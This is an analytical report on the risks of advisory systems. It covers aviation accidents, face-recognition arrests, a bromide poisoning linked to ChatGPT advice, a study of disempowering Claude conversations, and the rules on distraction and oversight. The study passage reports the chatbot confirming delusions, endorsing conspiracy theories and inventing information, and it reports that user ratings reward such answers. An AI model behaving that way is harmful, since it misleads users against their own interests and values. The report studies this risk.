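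The flight director can't have caused the accident alone, because the pilot had started climbing before the bars indicated a climb. At most, it contributed to his keeping the nose up. He had other reasons to doubt the stall warning. It had sounded briefly a little earlier and stopped, nothing on the display confirmed it, and he had learned in training to associate the shaking of a stalling aircraft with flying too fast as well as too slowly. Later the warning became misleading. It cut out when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so lowering the nose could bring it back. At least twice, the pilot responded to its return by raising the nose, which silenced it and made the stall worse.

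As a safeguard, the airline's procedure for unreliable airspeed includes switching off the flight directors, because they may mislead pilots. Both co-pilots noticed that they had lost their speed readings, but neither called for the procedure, which they had practised in the simulator only for failures in the minutes after take-off. The safeguard therefore depended on two startled pilots first diagnosing the problem correctly. The computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent, but the screens listed only the consequences, such as the autopilot's disconnection.

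The BEA recommended that European regulators review whether pilots should have to switch the flight director back on themselves, and whether the bars should disappear or give suitable guidance during a stall warning. It also asked for flight recorders to store the bars' positions. The recorder on this flight did not store them, so the investigators had to recalculate them from other data, which left gaps. They therefore knew much less about the advice the pilot saw than about how he moved the stick.

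### The collision over Überlingen

In the Überlingen accident, the advice was right, but one of the two crews did not follow it. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft.

Both aircraft had a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS). Each unit tracks other aircraft by exchanging radio signals with them. If a collision threatens, the two units coordinate opposite manoeuvres, and a voice in each cockpit announces "climb" or "descend". The pilots then have to fly the manoeuvre.

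BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators, records that the Boeing's collision-avoidance system announced "descend" 36 seconds before the collision. The captain switched off the autopilot about two seconds later and began to descend. The Tupolev's system announced "climb", but an air traffic controller in Zurich had just told the crew to descend, and they were already doing so. One of them pointed out that the system's instruction was to climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft kept descending until they collided.

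The Tupolev crew's choice was understandable. A controller has a radar picture of all the traffic and the authority to direct it, and by keeping a human in charge people usually mean preferring an experienced person's judgment to a machine's. But this controller had noticed the conflict too late. He was working alone while a colleague rested, which the BFU found his employer had tolerated for years. He also could not see what TCAS had advised. The Boeing's crew reported their descent to him only 13 seconds before the collision, because they had been busy carrying it out.

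The BFU lists incomplete and partly contradictory international, national and manufacturers' instructions on TCAS among the causes of the Überlingen collision. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* adds that national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted the international rules differently because the rules were ambiguous.

The investigators concluded that a crew must obey a TCAS advisory at once and tell the controller afterwards. In a passage reproduced in *Investigation Report May 2004*, they argue that checking the advisory with the controller or against other instruments could use up the time needed to avoid the collision. They add that the system makes sense only if crews everywhere comply. The Boeing's pilots followed the advisory but still died, because the manoeuvre was safe only if the other crew made the opposite one.

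European air traffic authorities already had evidence for such a rule. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), which was in preparation when the collision happened, describes five earlier events in which crews responded inadequately to advisories and made the situation less safe, and two in which they responded accurately and made it much safer. In one of the five, a controller had given an instruction opposite to the advisory, as at Überlingen. According to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, a pilot's account of the accident, international rules now also give the advisory priority over the controller's instruction.

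A duty to obey is reasonable for TCAS because it does one narrow job with direct measurements, pilots have seconds to respond, and each crew relies on the other to comply. Few other advisory systems meet these conditions, and a chatbot meets none of them. But pilots who must comply at once no longer filter out the system's errors, so safety depends on the accuracy of TCAS almost as much as if it were connected to the controls.

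### Arrests after face-recognition matches

Face recognition software compares a picture of a suspect with a large collection of photographs and lists the people who look most like the suspect. Police guidance and the companies that sell the software generally describe a match as a lead that officers must corroborate, according to Recording Law's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Facial Recognition Arrest (2026)* (2026). Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said in 2025 that a match does not by itself give police grounds for an arrest.

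In August 2024, Florida police arrested Robert Dillon, a 52-year-old from Fort Myers, on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. According to the ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest*, an employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had run grainy footage of the suspect through face-recognition software, which listed Dillon as a possible match. A restaurant worker then picked his photograph out of a line-up, and Jacksonville Beach police obtained a warrant.

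Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the software gave Dillon a similarity score of 93%. A similarity score measures how alike two images are, but an officer could easily read it as a 93% chance that Dillon was the man in the footage. Suppose a collection holds ten million faces, and one stranger in a million would score 93% or more against a blurred picture. A search would then return about ten strangers with such scores, even if the culprit was not in the collection.

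Dillon sued in June 2026. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which his lawyers filed the following month, alleges that the investigating officer treated the match as a near-certain identification and skipped routine steps that would have ruled him out. The ACLU of Florida says the warrant application left out that the suspect was a "regular" at the restaurant, whereas Dillon lived five hours away and had denied ever visiting the town. It says the application also left out that a search of number-plate cameras had found no sign of his car near the restaurant. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and no independent body has investigated the arrest as the BEA and the BFU investigated the accidents.

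If the account is right, the police did check the match with a witness, who confirmed it. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* explains why this kind of check is weak. The software has already picked out someone who looks like the suspect, so when the police show his photograph among others that look less like the suspect, a witness will naturally choose him. The organisation attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind. In other cases the only confirmation came from an officer who compared the two pictures after seeing the result. The witnesses and officers were judging resemblance, which the software had already measured, so their agreement added little to the original match.

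Information of a different kind, such as work records, is a better check. Jalil Richardson spent more than 50 days in jail after Jacksonville police accused him of stealing a vehicle. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he produced time sheets showing that he had been at work in North Carolina, according to Common Dreams. The sheriff's office replied that the software is just one of many tools its investigators use. Ban the Cams, a group that campaigns against the technology, describes another Floridian, Beau Burgess, who faced fraud and theft charges after a false match, in *New federal lawsuit cites WESH 2 reporting on wrongful arrest* (2026). A Louisiana sheriff's office paid $200,000 to settle a suit by Randal Reid, who had spent nearly a week in jail, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*.

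Automation bias would explain these arrests, but so would ordinary carelessness. A detective who settles for one line-up might also have settled for an anonymous tip. The software is distinctive in supplying suspects whom nobody would otherwise have considered. Dillon's complaint gives no other reason why police in Jacksonville Beach would have thought of a man who lived on the other side of the state.

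### A man who ate bromide

The man in the best-known medical case involving a chatbot had three months to question its advice, whereas a pilot has seconds to question a display and a detective has days or weeks. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

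A man had read about the harmful effects of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and noticed that all the advice was about sodium. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride. He later told his doctors that he had consulted ChatGPT and read that bromide could replace chloride. He bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt. Bromide was once a common ingredient of sedatives, and doctors knew its effects on the mind well a century ago. He recovered after three weeks in hospital.

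The doctors never saw the conversation. They suspect that the answer was about another use of bromide, such as cleaning, and may have been correct for that use, though he was not asking about it. They put a similar question to ChatGPT 3.5, the older of the two versions he might have used. The reply included bromide and a statement that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes his account plausible but cannot show what he read, because the answer would have depended on his wording and his earlier messages.

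It is also unclear how much the chatbot contributed. The man already had the theory and the plan, and he might have found bromide in a list of chemical relatives of chloride. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticises newspapers for sensationalising a less dramatic article. Still, the doctors point out that a medical expert would be very unlikely to mention sodium bromide to someone looking for a salt substitute. Asking a pharmacist one question could have stopped the experiment. The man had time to do so, but nothing required it and he seems to have felt no need.

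OpenAI responded by citing its terms of use, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*. Under those terms, its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and users should not treat the output as their only source of facts. The company added that its safety teams train its products to encourage people to seek professional advice. Terms of use are a poor safeguard for a man who thinks he is running a nutrition experiment rather than treating an illness, though they may matter in court.

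### What a case can and cannot establish

A well-documented case can show that advice can lead to harm in a particular way. Überlingen, for example, showed that a crew might fly against a correct collision warning. Cases also reveal details that few people would think to test in a laboratory, such as guidance bars that reappear on their own in a different mode, or a line-up that repeats the software's result. A designer can fix such a fault without knowing how often it causes harm.

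These cases cannot show how often people act on a system's advice, because investigators and doctors only write up the ones that end badly. To work out how often police make an arrest based on a wrong face-recognition match, one would also need to know how many wrong matches detectives looked into and dropped, and those don't lead to lawsuits. A dozen wrongful arrests could mean that police make an arrest on one wrong match in ten or one in ten thousand.

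Case reports also leave out the accidents that advice prevented. Suppose that a chatbot leads 10 people to poison themselves and persuades 40 others to throw away something dangerous. The 10 may appear in medical journals, but the 40 will not, because they never learn what they avoided. The journals would contain the same cases if the chatbot had helped nobody.

Aviation partly avoids this problem because it also records incidents that end well. EUROCONTROL could include two successes in its bulletin because radar and flight data record near-collisions that crews avoid. The BEA could also examine earlier flights that had lost their airspeed readings. The bars had disappeared and returned on those flights too, but the aircraft had stayed close to their flight paths. The return of the bars is therefore dangerous only in combination with other factors, which nobody could have learned from the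 crash alone.

Collecting more complaints does not show how often chatbots fail. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) gathered from Reddit 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments on seven chatbots and sorted the risks that users described. Wrong or unreliable answers came up most often. But the posts were among the most popular on their forums, and a chatbot with more users will attract more complaints, so the counts are weak evidence of how often each one fails. Estimating a failure rate requires a sample of ordinary use, including conversations in which nothing went wrong.

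### A sample of ordinary conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed a sample of 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic. The researchers wanted to know how often a conversation might "disempower" someone, which they define as leaving the person with false beliefs, with moral judgments that are not really their own, or acting against their own values.

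Language models, rather than people, read the conversations to protect users' privacy. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of risk. For example, it rated the risk to a user's grasp of reality as severe if Claude had confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information in the conversation. In conversations rated moderate or severe, Opus 4.5 also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user saying they had acted and regretted it.

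| Finding | Share of conversations | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk of distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 1 in 5,600 |

Although the rates are low, Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs, if it behaved like Claude and had similar users. Risk also varied by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health had a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

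Many of the worrying cases involved advice that people carried out. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written for them, and later told Claude that they had regretted it immediately or that "it wasn't me". Others came to believe conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and ended relationships or confronted people as a result. Signs of real harm were more common when users treated Claude as an authority or were strongly attached to it. This may be because people question a system's advice less when they think it knows better than they do, though these users may also have differed in other ways.

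The study's main limitation is that it examined each conversation separately. If Claude drafts a resignation letter and the user never mentions it again, the researchers cannot tell whether the user sent it, rewrote it or deleted it. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound. Regret is an especially poor sign of false beliefs, because people who still hold a false belief do not regret it, and most of the users who had adopted one kept believing it.

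Errors by the rating model could push the figures the other way. When people rated a set of conversations, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of theirs on the four-level scale. That agreement is respectable but a loose test for events this rare. If the model wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 10,000, those errors would account for more than half of the 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading the results as precise estimates.

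The percentages are also shares of all conversations, most of which contained no bad advice, so they don't measure how often people followed bad advice when they got it. Dividing the table's second row by its first would not give that rate, because the second row includes conversations with only a moderate risk. The study has no baseline without the chatbot. A friend might have endorsed the same suspicion or written a worse message, and the researchers did not count the conversations in which Claude talked someone out of a mistake.

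Users rated a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, as did those in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. The share fell below average only when people had acted or made a moral judgment against their own values. The risky conversations also became more common in this data between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether this was because Claude, its users or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed.

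Developers who train chatbots on such preferences could select for harmful advice. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program that scores answers by predicting how much people will like them. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, had Claude answer each one up to 32 times, and selected the answer the preference model scored highest. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as Claude's answers in general. A company that selected answers by thumbs-ups alone could expect a worse result, because users gave more thumbs-ups to the conversations that put them at risk.

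## Limits that regulators and standards set on advisory systems

Some rules impose lighter duties on a system because it can only advise. Others restrict a system whether or not it can act, because the operator's attention and judgment are limited. US medical-device law and European aviation guidance lean towards the first approach, rules on driver distraction take the second, and the European Union's AI Act contains both.

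The rules also differ in whether they check the device, the operator's attention, the operator's decisions or the resulting harm. Most check the device or the operator's attention, which a laboratory can test before the product goes on sale.

### The US limits on looking away

The US road safety agency's guidelines for electronic devices built into cars (NHTSA, 2013) do not distinguish between devices that can control the car and those that cannot. According to the guidelines, nothing a driver does with a device should be more distracting than tuning a radio by hand, a familiar task that the agency uses as its benchmark.

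NHTSA considers some activities so distracting that they don't need testing. It says carmakers should block drivers from typing messages, watching video, or reading web pages, social media or text messages while driving. Apple's instruction that CarPlay chatbots should not answer in text has a similar effect.

Other tasks that involve looking and touching have to pass a test. In one version, 24 people follow a car at 50 mph in a simulator and perform the task once. At least 21 of them must meet each of these limits:

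- No more than 15% of their glances away from the road last longer than two seconds.
- Their average glance away from the road lasts two seconds or less.
- Their glances away from the road add up to 12 seconds or less.

People often describe this as an 85% requirement, because 21 is the smallest whole number that is at least 85% of 24. The guidelines allow some glances of more than two seconds, although people also describe the requirement as a ban on them. A driver who looks away ten times may take two long glances, because the guidelines round 15% of ten up to two. Two glances of three seconds and eight of three-quarters of a second would pass, although the car travels 67 metres during each of the long ones.

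The test is also imprecise because it uses only 24 people. If a quarter of all drivers could not keep to one of the limits, a random group of 24 would still pass on that limit about one time in nine.

The car industry's guidelines have the same two-second limit for a glance but allow 20 seconds in total. At 50 mph, that is about 450 metres of travel, compared with 270 under the government's limit. Gemini Live's longer conversations met the industry's total but not the government's. Monk and colleagues note that research has not directly linked total glance time to crash risk, so neither total is a known boundary between safe and dangerous.

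NHTSA chose to measure glances because studies of real driving had linked looking away to crashes. It rejected measures such as lane-keeping because they had no established link to crashes. The tests in the guidelines therefore detect inattention only when the operator looks away.

NHTSA's limits are also voluntary, so they impose no penalty on a carmaker that ignores them. The agency said it made them voluntary because the technology was changing quickly, more research was needed, and differences between drivers made it hard to design a repeatable test.

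### The rules for voice that never came

NHTSA's 2013 guidelines do not cover voice tasks or phones that drivers bring into the car. The agency planned to deal with these in two later phases. It published a proposal for portable devices in December 2016 and promised guidelines for voice systems once it had done the necessary research. A chatbot in CarPlay runs on a phone and works mainly by voice, so it falls largely outside the 2013 guidelines.

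In comments that NHTSA printed with the guidelines, several organisations warned about the delay. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, pointed out that video of drivers cannot fully reveal mental distraction. It had investigated a 2004 crash in which a coach driver was using a hands-free phone. Consumers Union feared that carmakers would respond to the limits on text by reading messages and social media aloud to drivers in a continuous stream.

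NHTSA shared these concerns but did not yet know how to write a rule. Mental distraction varies with the person and the conversation, and a driver can be lost in thought without using a device. The agency expected to combine a detection response task with measurements of glances, and to set the pass mark by how drivers perform while tuning a radio. It also wondered whether it needed a test of speech recognition, or whether competition would make companies improve recognition enough. Recognition has since improved greatly without such a test, but competition gives companies less reason to shorten conversations that users enjoy.

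Monk and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that NHTSA had not yet published guidelines for voice systems. That still appears to be true, because the agency has been seeking permission to do more of the research. In February, NHTSA (2026) announced a plan to test six voice systems, including Apple CarPlay and Android Auto, with 144 drivers in a simulator. A later notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment; Distraction*, was still about submitting the plan to the White House budget office for approval.

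In the planned study, each driver will do three tasks by voice, the same three by touchscreen, and one more by voice only. The researchers will measure glances, steering, speed, pupil size, heart rate and responses to a vibrating device. On the last drive, an obstacle will suddenly appear while the driver is using either the voice system or the touchscreen. This test comes closer to measuring an outcome than anything in the 2013 guidelines, but only about 12 drivers per system will meet the obstacle while using voice, which is too few to rank the six systems.

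Consumer Reports' *CR comments to NHTSA on proposed information collection* identifies a more serious weakness in the plan, which does not explicitly include a drive with no extra task. Without one, the study could show that talking is better than using a touchscreen but not how much worse it is than just driving. Consumer Reports also objects that the drivers will already know their systems and that the researchers plan to record errors during training, before the measured drives. Both choices are likely to make voice systems look better than they are in ordinary use.

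The tasks may also be too simple to represent conversations with chatbots. NHTSA's example is asking for directions to a grocery store and adding a stop at a petrol station. Rules based on such commands might offer little guidance on a half-hour conversation.

### European cars watch the eyes

Europe has binding rules on distraction, but they too concern where the driver looks. Since July 2024, the EU has required new types of vehicle to have a system that warns distracted drivers (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)*, 2023). The requirement has applied to all new cars and vans since 7 July 2026 (European Commission, *Safer cars, safer roads*, 2026). In March 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted a regulation based on the European one (GlobalAutoRegs, *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, 2025). The UN regulation covers prolonged distraction of the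 driver's "visual focus".

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, goes further than the law. Under its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), cars can earn up to 25 points for monitoring the driver and responding to distraction, drowsiness or sudden illness. The table compares the protocol's limits with the others. The EU figures come from Collision Repair Mag's *Eyes On*.

| Rule | Limit on looking away | What it is for |
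|---|---|---|
| US guidelines | Average glance of 2 seconds, total of 12 seconds per task | Deciding which tasks to block while driving |
| Car industry guidelines | Glance of 2 seconds, total of 20 seconds per task | Designing built-in displays |
| EU law | 6 seconds at 20–49 km/h, 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more | Warning the driver |
| Euro NCAP | One look of 3 to 4 seconds, or 10 seconds within any 30 | Warning the driver or making safety systems more sensitive |

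Carmakers use the US test to decide in advance what drivers should be able to do, while the European figures apply to warning systems that respond after a driver has looked away for too long. Because of this difference in purpose, the European figures are not simply more lenient versions of the American ones.

Neither approach would detect a driver who is looking straight ahead but thinking about something else, as drivers did during the mental arithmetic in the Utah experiments. Euro NCAP lists talking, along with beards, glasses and poor light, among the conditions in which a monitoring system must keep working, so that part of its protocol treats conversation as an obstacle to measuring distraction rather than a possible cause of it.

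When a car's monitoring system detects a distracted or impaired driver, Euro NCAP expects the collision warning or automatic braking to start at least a fifth of a second earlier than usual. A driver absorbed in a conversation with a chatbot would also benefit from that extra time, but drivers get it only if they look away or are drowsy, drunk or ill.

Another part of the rating encourages voice control. Cars can earn up to five points for easy-to-use controls, and voice is the accepted way to enter a destination, call someone by name or choose a song. The car must have a dedicated button for the voice system and another way to do each task. Under Euro NCAP's *General Vehicle Controls Test Procedure* (2025), a native speaker sits in the car, normally parked, and reads out seven phrases, such as a request for directions to the nearest petrol station. The laboratory records how the car responds.

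This tests only the device, so it can show that the car understands a request, but not how hard the driver has to think while making it. Encouraging voice control is still reasonable for these tasks, since drivers in the MIT experiments looked away less when they made calls by voice than by hand. But a good score is not evidence that longer conversations are safe.

### Medical advice that a doctor can check

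American law on medical software gives more weight to the person who receives the advice. Software intended to diagnose or treat disease normally counts as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may require evidence of its safety before a company can sell it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from tests and monitoring equipment.
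- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
- It supports or advises a health professional, not a patient.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Software is therefore not exempt from device regulation just because it only gives advice. The mammography programs that mislead radiologists are not exempt, because they read images. A chatbot that advises patients does not qualify for the exemption either, but it may still avoid regulation. Whether software is a device depends on its intended use, and OpenAI states in its terms that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

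To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, how its method works, and what data and tests support it. The software should also flag when important patient information is missing. For example, a doctor can repeat a dose calculation if the software shows the patient's weight, kidney function and the published formula, but can't repeat the calculation behind a warning that shows only "high risk of sepsis".

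In 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly. Software generally had to offer a list of options, and a program that gave one specific recommendation did not qualify. Programs for urgent decisions did not qualify either. The FDA reasoned that automation bias is stronger when the doctor has no time to consider other information.

New guidance in January 2026 relaxed the first of these positions. The FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. There is a good argument for this, because listing unsuitable alternatives doesn't help a doctor decide. But if the software determines that only one option is appropriate, it has also ruled out the alternatives, and the doctor may not notice that one is missing.

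The exemption depends on what the software enables a doctor to do, and companies do not have to show that doctors do it. An explanation may even make doctors' decisions worse. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes an experiment on this in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2021, researchers gave 220 clinicians descriptions of patients and asked them to choose antidepressants. The clinicians chose less accurately when a program recommended the wrong treatment and gave a simple explanation.

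Language models make the condition harder to apply because a model can write a convincing clinical argument that may not describe how it arrived at its answer. A doctor can still properly review the recommendation by checking the argument against the patient's records and the medical literature, but this takes more work than reading the explanation and finding it plausible.

### Influence and oversight in the EU's AI Act

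The EU's 2024 AI Act imposes its main safety duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for purposes the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and deciding who receives public benefits. Many of these systems only score people or make recommendations, so a system is not exempt merely because it is advisory.

Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act exempts systems from high-risk classification if they pose no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. To qualify, a system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve something a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing a person's judgment, or do preparatory work. A system that profiles people, by using their personal data to assess or predict things about them, is always high-risk.

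For example, a program that converts job applications to a standard format would probably be exempt, but one that ranks the applicants would not be, even if a manager makes every hiring decision. This is a better test than whether the system can carry out actions itself, because the ranking may determine whose application the manager reads.

The company selling an advisory system assesses its influence in advance, but that influence depends on the workplace. Suppose a developer classifies a program that summarises applications as preparatory work. A careful recruiter uses the summaries to organise her reading, while a colleague with 300 applications and one afternoon reads only the summaries. The program has little influence on her decisions but a great deal on his, whatever intended use the developer has documented.

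Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, their possible tendency to rely too much on the output, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for decisions that people make.

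Article 14 is unusually direct in recognizing that advice has hazards of its own. But knowing about automation bias does not ensure that people resist it, and Skitka's students still followed many wrong instructions after learning about it. Article 14 sets no limit on how often people may follow wrong advice and does not explicitly require anyone to measure how often they do.

The article is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities if it would be disproportionate. A second check adds little, however, if it only repeats the software's comparison.

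The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for most of the listed purposes and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. A company should therefore check the amended law to find out whether Article 14 already binds it.

Most of this would not affect a general chatbot in a car, because conversation with drivers is not among the listed high-risk purposes. The chatbot's developer has other duties under the Act, such as making clear to people that they are talking to an AI, but the Act does not limit how much a chatbot may distract drivers.

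### Levels of authority in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, sorts AI into three levels by how authority is divided between the system and the person. At Level 1, the AI helps the crew take in and analyse information (1A) or choose what to do (1B), but the crew decides and acts. At Level 2, the person and the AI work as a team, and the AI can carry out decisions under the person's direction or supervision. At Level 3, the AI decides and acts with much less human involvement or none.

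Requirements generally increase with the level, so an advisory system starts with lighter ones. This is sensible if the crew can reject the advice in practice. But a system that tells pilots to climb within seconds would count as assistance if the pilots move the controls, even if the airline's rules oblige them to obey. The collision-avoidance system in the Überlingen accident worked this way, although it does not use machine learning. Classifying it as assistance would have been accurate about who moved the controls but misleading about how free the pilots were to reject its advice.

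EASA reduces this problem by also considering how serious a failure would be. An assistant that suggests a quieter radio frequency and one that suggests where to land after an engine failure may both be Level 1, but the developer of the second would need much stronger evidence that it works. Of the approaches here, this gives the most weight to outcomes, though developers have to estimate them in advance.

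### When advice should count as automation

Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS proposes a "presumption of automation by default", which is the opposite of the assumption behind the FDA's exemption. Under this presumption, an organisation should treat the system as if it were acting alone and put effective oversight in place. The EDPS document is advice on good practice and does not interpret the law, but it gives the fullest account here of what the human must be able to do.

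The European Data Protection Supervisor takes four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. The operator needs a means of intervening, enough information to judge the system's output, real freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the job. Engineers can build the first two into the system, but the operator's freedom and intentions depend mostly on the employer.

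Staff in Polish job centres were formally allowed to change how a program classified unemployed people, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia, officials were supposed to review automated demands for the repayment of benefits, but their targets rewarded them for issuing more demands. Someone who inspected only the software would have missed both problems.

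Reviewers may also have good intentions less often than rules assume. The EDPS cites an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more inclined to follow recommendations from an AI designed to be fair than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. A reviewer who shares the system's bias will not correct it, however much time and information they have.

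The presumption requires someone to determine when reliance is heavy, and the rate at which people agree with a system can be a misleading measure. An audit in Spain found that police accepted the recommendations of a program that assesses the risk of domestic violence in 95% of cases. Perfect reviewers would have done the same if the program was right 95% of the time, but if it was right less often, the police accepted some of its mistakes. Auditors need to know which recommendations were wrong to interpret the agreement rate.

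The European Data Protection Supervisor describes an airport security system that inserts images of fictional weapons and other threats into luggage X-rays at unpredictable moments, then tells the screener whether they noticed. This measures the screener's decisions during ordinary work and may also keep them alert. The method requires that the test can be revealed before anyone is harmed. A hospital could do something similar with old scans, but testing a driver with false directions in traffic would be unsafe.

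## How to measure the risk of an advisory system and put an upper limit on it

A system could satisfy the rules on both distraction and human oversight and still do more harm than good. Whether it does depends on how often it is wrong, how often people go along with it, and how much it distracts them. A short formula puts these together:

added harm per use = e × f × h + d − b

Here e is the rate of wrong advice, f is the follow rate on wrong advice, and h is the chance that following it causes harm. Their product is the harm from the content effect. The term d is the harm from the attention effect, and it can be negative, for instance if talking keeps a drowsy driver awake. The harm that good advice prevents is b. Every term must count the same kind of harm, such as an injury, over the same kind of use, such as one question asked while driving. A negative total means the system prevents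 more harm than it causes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driving assistant gives wrong advice in 1% of uses (e = 0.01), drivers follow 60% of that advice (f = 0.6), and one in ten of the errors they follow causes harm (h = 0.1). Distraction causes harm in 2 of every 10,000 uses (d = 0.0002). Leaving b aside, the added harm is

0.01 × 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.0002 = 0.0008,

or 8 harms per 10,000 uses. If a machine carried out the same advice automatically, every error would take effect, but there would be no operator to distract. It would cause 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 10 harms per 10,000. By rejecting 40% of the errors, the drivers prevent 4 harms, but distraction adds 2, so half of the gain is lost.

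The comparison changes again when we include b, because operators also reject good advice. Suppose that good advice would prevent 20 harms per 10,000 uses if a machine always carried it out, and that drivers ignore a quarter of it. The advisory system then prevents 15 harms and causes 8, a net reduction of 7, while the automatic one prevents 20 and causes 10, a net reduction of 10. Real operators can be at least this sceptical. In a simulated ward, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) showed 38 doctors dose recommendations that supposedly came from an AI, as reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, but also 29% of the safe ones.

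### When people trust the system more

The table shows how the invented example changes with accuracy and trust. The last four columns give harms per 10,000 uses, again without b.

| Situation | e | f | From wrong advice | From distraction | Advisory total | Automatic total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1% | 60% | 6 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Drivers follow nearly everything | 1% | 95% | 9.5 | 2 | 11.5 | 10 |
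| Slightly more accurate, more trusted | 0.8% | 80% | 6.4 | 2 | 8.4 | 8 |
| Much more accurate, followed nearly always | 0.2% | 95% | 1.9 | 2 | 3.9 | 2 |

With these numbers, the advisory system is safer than the automatic one only while drivers follow less than 80% of its errors. Above that, they reject too few errors to make up for the distraction. A small improvement in accuracy can increase harm if it makes drivers less critical, but a large enough improvement reduces the harm from wrong advice because the follow rate f can't exceed 1. For example, if drivers follow 60% of errors, removing more than 40% of the errors reduces this harm even if drivers then follow all the rest. Once the system is very accurate, most of the remaining harm comes from distraction, so shortening its answers may reduce harm more than correcting them.

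Some evidence suggests that better advice makes people check less. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and varied the quality of the AI that advised them. According to an Innovation Growth Lab summary, recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI. This is one experiment, and most research has found that AI advice helps people on average. But the drop in effort is what we would expect if accuracy raises f.

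*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) suggests how trust stays high. People discussed hard reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they accepted the advice of the always-right chatbot 67% of the time and that of the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the two chatbots were about equally persuasive. Trust tended to start high and fall only when people saw mistakes, rather than grow with a good record, and an accurate system makes few mistakes to see. Students who tried the two-choice questions beforehand got 47% right, about what guessing would give, so people could hardly have spotted the errors unaided. Drivers on familiar roads would probably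 notice more errors.

The formula also gives the harm per use, so total harm can rise if people use a better system more. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate, the agency approves 50% more harmful applications than before.

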